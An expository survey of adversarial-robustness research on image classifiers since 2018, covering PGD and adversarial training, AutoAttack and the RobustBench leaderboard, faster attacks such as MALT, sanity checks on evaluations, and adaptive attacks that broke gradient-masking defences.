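# Progress in defences against adversarial examples since 2018

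## What is an adversarial example, and how well did defences work in 2018?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. A classifier (a model that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes) labels the original correctly. An attacker then changes the colour values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the same classifier mislabels the altered copy, often with high confidence. Lecture notes from MIT define the term more broadly, as any input that an attacker has crafted to make a model misbehave in a chosen way.

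Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and others pointed out that spammers could get past the simple classifiers in spam filters by adding harmless words to a message. Interest grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in neural networks that classify images. In one of their examples, AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, classified a picture of a dog as an ostrich. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) surveys the work that followed. Researchers have since built adversarial examples for object detection and tracking, and one perturbation will often fool several different models. The practical worry is about classifiers that somebody has a reason to deceive, such as those used for face recognition or malware detection.

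### The formal definition

Take an image x, written as a list of d numbers, with correct label y. A classifier f returns a score for each of C classes and predicts the class with the highest score. A perturbation δ is another list of d numbers, which the attacker adds to x. In the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use, the attack succeeds if

$$\arg\max_{c}\, f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

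The left-hand condition is that the top-scoring class for the altered image is wrong. The right-hand condition is that the size of the change, measured by some norm, stays within the perturbation bound ε. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) also requires that the classifier was right about x to begin with and that x + δ is a valid image, with every colour value between 0 and 1.

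The definition also assumes that ε is small enough for y to remain the right answer for x + δ. If ε were large enough, an attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, and a classifier that answered "dog" would be right. Researchers therefore choose bounds small enough that no allowed change should alter what the picture shows.

The norm, the bound and the attacker's knowledge together make up the threat model, and a robustness figure means little without one.

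### Two norms and a small patch of image

Most of the literature uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σ δᵢ²). Suppose a patch of four grey pixels has the values 100, 120, 130 and 90 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and compare two ways of altering it:

| Change to the four pixels | New values | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
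|---|---|---|---|
| +8, −8, +8, −8 | 108, 112, 138, 82 | 8 | √(4 × 64) = 16 |
| +16, 0, 0, 0 | 116, 120, 130, 90 | 16 | √256 = 16 |

The two changes have the same ℓ2 length, but only the first is allowed under an ℓ∞ bound of 8. An ℓ∞ bound lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly, whereas an ℓ2 bound limits the overall size of the change and lets the attacker concentrate it in one place.

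The most common bound is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Software usually rescales colour values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, so 8/255 (about 0.031) means that each value may change by at most 8 on the original scale. A mid-grey value of 128, for example, can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. In some papers that use the original scale, the same bound is written as ε = 8.

Most of the measurements use three datasets. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. The version of ImageNet used in these tests has much larger photographs in a thousand classes. Croce and colleagues set the bounds at 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for the two CIFAR datasets, and at 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet.

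The two CIFAR bounds allow different attacks. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the ℓ∞ limit, the ℓ2 length of the change is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker may change a single value by 0.5, half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so robust accuracy under one bound does not establish robust accuracy under the other.

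*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) concludes that a bound of 8/255 is unrealistically strong. It presents evidence that even simple detectors pick out nearly all the images that a standard set of attacks produces at this bound. That is some reason not to read the scores as forecasts of real attacks. It is a weaker objection to using them to compare classifiers, since every classifier faces the same bound, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool that too. Another limitation is that resistance to small ℓp changes is necessary for robustness but, as Croce and colleagues concede, not sufficient. A classifier might pass this test and still fail when somebody rotates the picture or shifts its colours.

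### Accuracy, and what the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share it gets right under every perturbation within the bound. Nobody can compute this for a large network. For ℓp bounds the problem is NP-hard even when the network has a single layer, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. In practice, testers attack each image and count how many the classifier still gets right. Every failure they find is real, but a weak attack can miss some, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. A better attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

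A white-box attacker has the model's weights and full details of its defence. A black-box attacker has neither, and either queries the model and learns from its answers, or builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and hopes they also fool the target. White-box attacks are the harder test of a defence and the usual one, partly because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret.

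### How the standard attack works

Attacking a network means solving an optimisation problem. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with weights θ on an input x with correct label y. The loss is typically the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a high loss means that this probability is low. The attacker looks for the allowed perturbation δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible.

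The cheapest way is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each colour value, the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM computes it once, at the original image, and moves every value the full distance ε in that direction. This would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear across the whole allowed set, but the loss of a deep network usually curves.

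Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bends by taking many small steps and reading the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, with the update

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big).$$

For the ℓ∞ norm the procedure runs as follows.

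1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value at the current point.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Apply the projection Π, which returns the image to the allowed set. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, gives the ℓ∞ case: it is just clipping, so a value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit. Clip again to keep the image valid.
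5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times, then check the predicted label.

Take a pixel whose original value is 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the random start puts it at 105 and the loss keeps rising with brightness, it goes to 107, then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. There it stays unless the gradient changes sign, which can happen because the other pixels are moving too. In the ℓ2 version each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it grows longer than ε. (The word "descent" is a little odd for a method that climbs the loss. It is descent on the negative of the loss, and Cevher considers the usual name incorrect.)

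An attack that follows gradients can fail even when adversarial examples remain close to the input, because the defence hides or distorts the gradients. This is called gradient masking. Rounding the input to a few levels does it, because the gradient is then zero almost everywhere. Mądry and colleagues (2017) report an unintended case in the preprint of their paper. They had trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to resist ℓ∞ changes. When they ran PGD in the ℓ2 norm, it found no adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, a change large enough to alter which digit the picture shows. An attack that used only the network's decisions, not its gradients, showed that the network was far more fragile. They guess that its first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which flattened the gradient. Most of the new defences that outsiders re-examined in 2018 depended on some form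 of masking.

### Three families of defence

- Training methods change how the classifier learns, so that the network itself resists perturbations.
- Input processing and detection leave the classifier as it is, and either clean each image before classification or flag it as suspicious.
- Provable methods supply a mathematical proof, image by image, that no perturbation within the bound changes the answer.

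Except for one training method, the first two families of defences had a poor record up to 2018. Mądry and colleagues list defensive distillation (retraining a network on the softened outputs of another), feature squeezing (reducing the detail in the input) and several detectors, and note that attackers had since bypassed most of them with stronger, adaptive methods. Attackers cannot bypass provable methods this way, but two years later Croce and Hein still judged those methods uncompetitive on CIFAR-10 at large bounds.

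### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Mądry and colleagues did not invent the idea of training on adversarial examples; earlier work had done it with one-step attacks. What they added was this formulation, and the argument that everything depends on how well one solves the inner problem. If the inner maximum is very small at every image, then by definition no allowed perturbation fools the network. If an attack finds only a poor approximation to the maximum, a small training loss carries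 no such promise.

Each round of training runs PGD against the current network to replace every image in a batch with an adversarial version, then updates the weights in the usual way on the altered images. Danskin's theorem supports finding the worst perturbation first and then treating it as a constant during the update. It says that when a function of θ is the maximum over δ of some smooth function, its gradient at θ is the gradient of that smooth function with δ held at the maximising value. The theorem does not strictly apply here, since common network components have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The justification for the shortcut is instead empirical, because the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

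PGD could also get stuck at a poor local maximum and miss a perturbation with a much higher loss, because the inner problem is not concave. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of test images and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended in many places, far apart, but at nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, and hence that a network trained against PGD should resist all such attackers. This remains a conjecture, because random restarts cannot rule out a rare, isolated maximum, and the MNIST case above shows that PGD can miss adversarial examples when a network's gradients are uninformative.

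Why not train against FGSM, which needs one gradient computation per image instead of seven or more? The preprint has the numbers for CIFAR-10, with the same wide network trained in three ways and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale:

| Trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
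| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

In the middle row, the network trained on FGSM examples does better on FGSM-altered images than on unaltered ones, which should not happen if the attack were making the images harder to classify. It classifies no PGD-altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. FGSM produces only one altered version of each image for a given network, so the network learns to handle this narrow set of alterations, or even to infer the label from them. The loss can stay high everywhere else in the allowed set. PGD prevents this because it starts from a new random point each time the image is used in training and adjusts its direction at every step. The difference fades at small ε, where the loss is nearly linear across the allowed set and FGSM ends up near the point PGD would find.

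Network size also mattered. In a network a tenth as wide, PGD training reached 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% under PGD, so the extra width mostly improved clean accuracy. On MNIST, the smallest networks could learn the ordinary task, but after PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. A boundary that keeps a box of points around each image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

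### The starting line

The PGD-trained network already did well on MNIST, where it kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack in the 2018 paper, at the large bound of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was only 45.8% under the hardest test attack, which Mądry and colleagues described as "still far from satisfactory". That attack took twenty steps. The attack used in training took seven steps of size 2, enough to move a colour value across most of the 16-level range open to it.

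Accuracy in their tests also depended heavily on what the attacker knew. It was 64.2% when the adversarial examples came from an independently trained copy of the network. When they came from a copy trained on ordinary images, it was 86.0%, barely below the 87.3% on clean images, so testing with only that attack could have made the problem look solved.

The baseline for later work comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that re-tests classifiers with a common set of attacks called AutoAttack. Its CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 includes the adversarially trained 2018 model, a WideResNet-34-10 (a convolutional network with 34 layers, ten times the standard width). This model correctly classifies 87.14% of the 10,000 test images before the attack (its clean accuracy) and 44.04% after it (its robust accuracy), so the attack overturns about half of its correct answers. An ordinarily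 trained network in the same table falls from 94.78% to 0.0%. That network is a slightly smaller WideResNet-28-10, but six layers do not explain a gap of that size.

The robust figure is lower than the 45.8% in the paper because the attack is stronger, and a stronger attack can only lower an upper bound. The drop is about two points from the paper's figure, or exactly three from the 47.04% that Croce and Hein list as the reported value for the network they tested, whose clean accuracy also differs slightly from the paper's. They attribute the weakness of ordinary PGD to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss stops rising after a few iterations, and further steps of the same length do not help. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the right answer approaches 1. Multiplying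 all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, leaving the attack without a useful gradient even though none of the network's decisions change. With a self-adjusting step size and the same cross-entropy loss, accuracy was 44.75%, and adding attacks that work differently lowered it to 44.04%.

A loss of two or three points was small by the standards of the time. In 2020 Croce and Hein still counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated. In their tests, several newer defences with published figures well above 47% scored below the 2018 model.

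## How is the robustness of a classifier measured?

Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound can be a loose one. Let S again be the set of allowed perturbations, and let δ_A(x) be the one that an attack A produces for image x. Over n test images,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}[\text{correct on }x_i+\delta]\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{correct on }x_i+\delta_A(x_i)],$$

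where **1**[·] is 1 if the classifier gives the right label and 0 if it does not. The true robust accuracy is on the left and the measured one on the right. The inequality holds for any attack, because δ_A(x) is one of the perturbations over which the minimum runs. It puts no limit on the gap, though. An "attack" that returned every image unchanged would satisfy it too, and would report the clean accuracy.

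According to Croce and Hein, most papers on new defences in 2020 still relied on PGD or a weaker attack, usually with settings that the defence's own designers had chosen. PGD needs a step size, a number of steps, a number of restarts and a loss function. A bad choice of any of these makes the attack miss adversarial examples, which inflates the published score. The designers cannot tell from the score alone whether the defence worked or the attack was badly set up. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of correctable errors in how they were applied, and that people who have just put great effort into a defence are inclined to believe in it. They also estimate that only one paper re-examined earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones, so few outsiders were looking for these mistakes.

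Copying attack settings from an earlier paper was also unreliable, because the best settings depend on the model. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with three fixed step sizes on every non-random model in their study, the best step size varied from model to model. Another common mistake was to test a model with the same attack used to generate its training examples. That test would have made the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues look much more robust than it was.

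### AutoAttack: removing the settings

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks whose settings Croce and Hein fixed in advance for all models and datasets. Two of the four use a modified PGD called APGD (Auto-PGD), which chooses its own step size. Each update keeps some of the previous movement:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+0.75\,(z_{k+1}-x_k)+0.25\,(x_k-x_{k-1})\big),$$

where z_{k+1} is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach from x_k, and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. The step size starts at 2ε, which is enough to carry a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. At a series of checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if either of two things has happened:

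- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the last checkpoint left the step size alone, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

Each time it halves the step size, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss found so far. With a budget of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the step size drops from 2ε to ε. The early checkpoints are far apart to give large steps time to explore the allowed set, and the later ones are close together because by then the search is refining a good point.

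A new loss function strengthened the attack more than the new step-size rule did. With the cross-entropy loss, the average robust accuracy of 43 models built to resist ℓ∞ attacks was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. When Croce and Hein gave APGD their own loss instead, the average fell to 48.53%.

That loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), "logits" being the usual name for the scores a network gives to the classes. If z is the list of scores, y the correct class, and h₁ and h₃ the highest and third-highest scores, then

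$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{h_1-h_3}.$$

The DLR loss is positive only when some wrong class outscores the right one. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels within each difference. Multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Neither change affects the classifier's decisions.

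Cross-entropy lacks this protection. If an image gets scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The probability of the correct class is about 0.87, so the cross-entropy is about 0.14 and has a usable gradient. If the scores are multiplied by 100, the DLR loss is still −0.5, but the probability of the correct class differs from 1 by only about e⁻²⁰⁰. The computer rounds this difference to zero, and the cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly zero. One network in the study had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. APGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.67%, whereas APGD with a DLR loss lowered it to 41.16%.

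AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t. The numerator is z_t − z_y and the denominator is h₁ − (h₃ + h₄)/2, where h₄ is the fourth-highest score. The attack targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so nine targets cover all the wrong ones.

The other two attacks are FAB (the fast adaptive boundary attack) and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within ε. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat. It follows the gradients of the scores themselves, and often works on models whose loss gradients are misleading. AutoAttack runs FAB for 100 steps against each of nine targets. Square Attack is a black-box method that needs no gradients.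 It makes random changes to square patches of the image, reads the network's scores, and keeps a change if it brings the image closer to misclassification. It is limited to 5,000 queries per image.

### One score from four attacks

The four attacks run in a fixed order, each only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail to make the classifier mislabel it. The figures below are invented, but resemble those of Mądry and colleagues' 2018 model.

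| Stage | Images going in | Newly misclassified | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,000 | 130 | 870 |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 870 | 420 | 450 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 450 | 6 | 444 |
| FAB | 444 | 2 | 442 |
| Square Attack | 442 | 1 | 441 |

The clean accuracy is 87.0% and the robust accuracy 44.1%. If the tester had instead run each attack separately on all 870 images, leaving 450, 445, 449 and 531 of them correctly classified, the best single attack would have given a robust accuracy of 44.5%. The combined score is lower because the attacks fail on different images. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it withstands every attack, so the combined score can never exceed the score from any single attack. Changing the order of the attacks would change the running time but not the result, apart from some randomness in the attacks.

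For a network with ordinary adversarial training, the combination makes little difference. It matters far more when a defence happens to defeat one kind of search. These are real results on CIFAR-10 from Croce and Hein, in per cent, with ε at or very near 8/255:

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training (2018) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
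| Replacement for the usual training loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Training that regularises the network's Jacobian (its matrix of gradients) | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Discontinuous activation function | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

A tester using only APGD with cross-entropy would have ranked the replacement training loss as by far the best defence in the table, although its true robust accuracy is zero. FAB found no adversarial examples for the network with the discontinuous activation function. APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks, and was less than 12 points behind the best attack on every model.

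### How far the published figures fell

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 non-random models from recent defence papers, using the same settings throughout. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The fall was more than 10 points for 13 models, about a quarter of the total, and more than 30 points for eight. The median fall, calculated from their tables, was 3.9 points. The largest was from 64.25% to zero, for a classifier of handwritten digits. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the model's designers had obtained using a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, a test that required much more computation.

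For classifiers with a random component, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient computations at each APGD step because the gradient changes from one run to the next. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can make them fail. In seven of nine evaluations of these classifiers, the score fell by more than 10 points.

AutoAttack's figures may still be too high. This can be checked for one of the 49 models, a digit classifier trained so that its designers could prove a minimum robust accuracy. The designers proved 93.32% and AutoAttack gave 93.96%, so AutoAttack's figure was at most 0.64 points too high. That is reassuring, but only for a network built to be easy to analyse. No such check was available for the best CIFAR-10 models.

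### RobustBench's rules

A common test is useful for ranking defences only if it works about equally well on all of them, so Croce and colleagues restrict which classifiers may enter the RobustBench leaderboard.

- The classifier must have gradients that are, in general, not zero. If a defence rounds its input to a few levels, for instance, three of the four attacks have nothing to follow.
- The classifier must not use randomness when it labels an image. A random classifier can give two answers to the same image, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
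- The classifier must not run an optimisation procedure each time it labels an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is very expensive or very difficult.

Croce and colleagues argue that most uncertified defences that break these rules make gradient-based attacks harder but add little real robustness. They concede that the rules may discourage research on the kinds of defence they exclude. Including those defences would have meant listing scores that nobody could compare, since each one needs an attack designed for it. Many methods that clean an image before classifying it fall outside the rules, so their published figures have not been checked by the same test.

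To get an entry, designers must publish a paper and hand over the trained network, and the maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a network using the designers' own AutoAttack figure, but they mark it as unverified. In the cases that Croce and colleagues timed, one evaluation took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on a single graphics processor. Fragile networks are quicker to test because the first attack succeeds on most of their images, which then need no further attacks.

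AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even a network that satisfies all three rules. The software therefore prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. An attacker who can see the gradients has more information than Square Attack, which is a black-box attack, so Square Attack should find very little that the others missed. If it finds a lot, the gradients are probably misleading. In the example of 1,000 images, Square Attack broke one more image, or 0.1 points, which is below the threshold. Croce and colleagues added the warning after they found that AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of the network with the discontinuous activation function.

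RobustBench reports robust accuracy in two columns. The "AutoAttack" column gives the result of the standard test, and the "best known" column gives the lowest accuracy found in any evaluation, including attacks that outsiders designed for that network. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, the columns differed by at most 0.06 points (64.64% against 64.58% in the third). The "best known" figure is always at least as close to the true robust accuracy, but it depends on how much effort people have put into attacking each entry. If nobody has tried attacks beyond the standard test, the two columns agree, but that agreement is no evidence that the figure is right.

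### A faster standard test

Croce and colleagues said they would replace AutoAttack if another attack without adjustable settings consistently beat it using a similar amount of computation. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) presents one candidate. MALT changes only the choice of target classes. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, but on ImageNet that leaves 990 untried, and a high-scoring class is not always the easiest to reach.

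MALT takes the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes and ranks each class j by

$$\frac{z_\ell-z_j}{\lVert\nabla z_\ell-\nabla z_j\rVert},$$

where ℓ is the class that the network predicts for the original image. The top of the fraction is the gap in scores that the attacker has to close, and the bottom is how fast that gap can close as the image changes. For a linear classifier the ratio is exactly the ℓ2 distance to the boundary with class j. Suppose that class A is 2 behind and the gap closes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, while class B is 3 behind and the gap closes at a rate of 3. AutoAttack prefers A, but B is only half as far away. MALT then runs APGD with the targeted DLR loss on the nine classes with the smallest ratios. In one ImageNet example, the class that worked ranked only 52nd by score.

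A deep network is not linear, so the ranking could be wrong a short distance away from the original image. Melamed and colleagues prove that the gradient stays nearly constant over such distances for a two-layer network under restrictive assumptions about the data. Their measurements on large networks are consistent with this.

For an image that no attack breaks, MALT needs 1,900 passes through the network and AutoAttack needs 9,727, including 5,000 for Square Attack. In timed runs, MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. It broke every image that AutoAttack broke, and usually a few more. Robust accuracy was lower under MALT by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points on five ImageNet models and by 0 to 0.07 points on four CIFAR-100 models. With 5,000 test images, a difference of 0.06 points is three images.

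The practical gain is therefore mostly in speed. The small differences are also mild evidence that AutoAttack was already close to the limit of what attacks of this type can achieve on adversarially trained networks. Melamed and colleagues report no results for CIFAR-10, where the new ranking could hardly add much because AutoAttack already targets all nine wrong classes. MALT relies on gradients alone, and its tests used models from the top of RobustBench, where gradients are mostly reliable. On an unfamiliar defence, a tester who dropped Square Attack to save time would also lose its warning that gradients may be misleading.

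### Sanity checks on the attack

To test a defence that RobustBench excludes, its designers have to build or adapt an attack. Carlini and colleagues list many ways to tell whether such an attack is working. Most of these checks compare two results when it is known beforehand which should be higher.

- Raise ε until accuracy reaches zero. With no bound at all, an attacker can replace the picture with one from another class, so an attack that still fails has a fault. An ℓ∞ bound of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image into plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.
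- Check that a larger ε never helps the defence. Every perturbation within the smaller bound is also available within the larger one.
- Compare many steps with one step. PGD should beat FGSM, and if it does not, its step size may be too large.
- Double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original number was too small. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 usually settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, but one defence required a million.
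- Compare white-box attacks with black-box attacks and with random noise, image by image. If 10,000 random perturbations turn up an adversarial example that the gradient-based attack missed, the attack needs work.
- For a random defence, fix the random choice and attack again. If the attack fails even then, the randomness is not what stopped it.
- Score each image by the strongest attack against it, as AutoAttack does, and avoid averaging over attacks.

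Carlini and colleagues call the list of checks "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence can pass every check, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defences of the time, did not pass all of them. The checks can help researchers find a broken attack, but passing them all does not prove that an attack is good. Croce and Hein found that some researchers who had tried to follow this advice still evaluated their defences incorrectly.

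### Planting a weakness on purpose

One item on the list is to run the attack on a deliberately vulnerable model. But an attack may succeed on an ordinary weak model and still fail on the defended one, because the defence obstructs it in some special way. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) solves this by planting the weakness inside the defended network. The procedure for each test image is as follows.

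1. Draw random perturbed copies of the image, some well within the bound ε and others exactly at it.
2. Pass all the copies through the defended network, and record the output of its second-to-last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has two classes, and train it to separate the inner copies (together with the original image) from the boundary copies. If it cannot do this perfectly, skip the image.
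4. Run the designers' own attack on the new two-class network, starting from the original image.

Every boundary copy is now an adversarial example, since it lies within the bound and gets a different label from the original. An adequate attack should find one. All the layers except the last are unchanged, so anything in them that hides or distorts gradients in the real defence also does so in the test. The test score is the share of images for which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

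The planted weakness must not be too easy to find, so the testers also try about as many random perturbations as the attack makes queries, and the attack has to do much better than these. They can make the test harder by moving the new boundary closer to the planted examples. They did this for one defence whose robust accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the test became harder, the success rates of PGD and APGD fell while FAB's stayed at 100%, so the test distinguished the effective attack from the two weaker ones.

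Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. Two of those 11 defences had not previously been broken. For one of them, the attack found the planted example for only 4% of images because of a bug: the normalisation layers kept updating their statistics while the attack ran, which changed the network's behaviour. After the testers froze those layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect score on the test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

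The other defence was a detector, which rejects suspicious images. Detectors are evaluated with two tests. In one, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the other, one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test by luck but should not pass both. The designers' attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

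Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it corrected the network's mistakes on some images. The test cannot detect this error because its two-class network always labels the original image correctly. In the other, the planted adversarial examples were too easy, and random search found them more than 75% of the time.

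All 13 defences were breakable, so the study gives no direct estimate of how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a defence that works. The nearest substitute is the set of attacks that broke the defences, nine of which passed the test. The other four may have room for improvement, in which case their rejections would also be correct. The test must be adapted for networks that do not end in an ordinary linear layer, which may be hard or impossible for some designs.

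### Sampling error

A perfect attack would still leave the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of images. If a classifier's robust accuracy over all images of the same kind is p, its score on n randomly chosen images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 73.7% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.737\times0.263}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0044,$$

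or 0.44 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 72.8% to 74.6%. RobustBench uses 5,000 images for ImageNet, and there the standard error at 60% is 0.69 points.

Croce and colleagues report a much smaller spread, under 0.02 points, from repeating AutoAttack on the same images with different random starts. This spread shows how repeatable the attack is, but it leaves out the variation that comes from which images are in the test set. A larger test set reduces that sampling error but has no effect on the error from a weak attack.

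Comparisons between two classifiers are more precise than these figures suggest, because both face the same images. Some images are hard for every classifier and others easy for every classifier, and neither kind affects the difference between two scores. Only the images on which the classifiers disagree count. If the first classifier alone is right on b images and the second alone on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

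$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

Suppose that two classifiers score 73.7% and 73.0% on the same 10,000 images, with only the first correct on 385 images and only the second correct on 315. The standard error of the 0.7-point difference is 0.26 points, so the lead is about 2.6 standard errors and probably real. With separate random samples of 10,000 images, the standard error would have been 0.63 points, and the same lead could easily have been due to chance. The calculation requires the results for each image, because the two scores alone don't show how often only one classifier is correct. For a difference as large as that between 44.04% and 73.71%, the choice of formula hardly matters, because the scores would be more than 40 standard errors apart even with separate samples.

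## Why do many reported gains shrink under adaptive attacks?

A defence that masks its gradients does not remove adversarial examples, and an attacker who knows how the defence works can often find them by another method. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence after that defence has been fully specified, and is limited only by the threat model. Many published defences have lost most of their robust accuracy under such attacks, and some have lost all of it.

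### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine defence papers at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their name for gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, always within the threat model that the defence's designers had chosen.

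The gradients failed for three reasons. Some defences contained a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others made random choices, so the gradient changed between runs. A third group passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrank almost to zero or became extremely large during backpropagation.

Both defences that survived the attacks by Athalye and colleagues were forms of adversarial training. The attacks could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network below 47%. The other defence, a variant that needs less computation, kept only 15% accuracy with perturbations limited to about half the usual size, but its designers had claimed little more than that.

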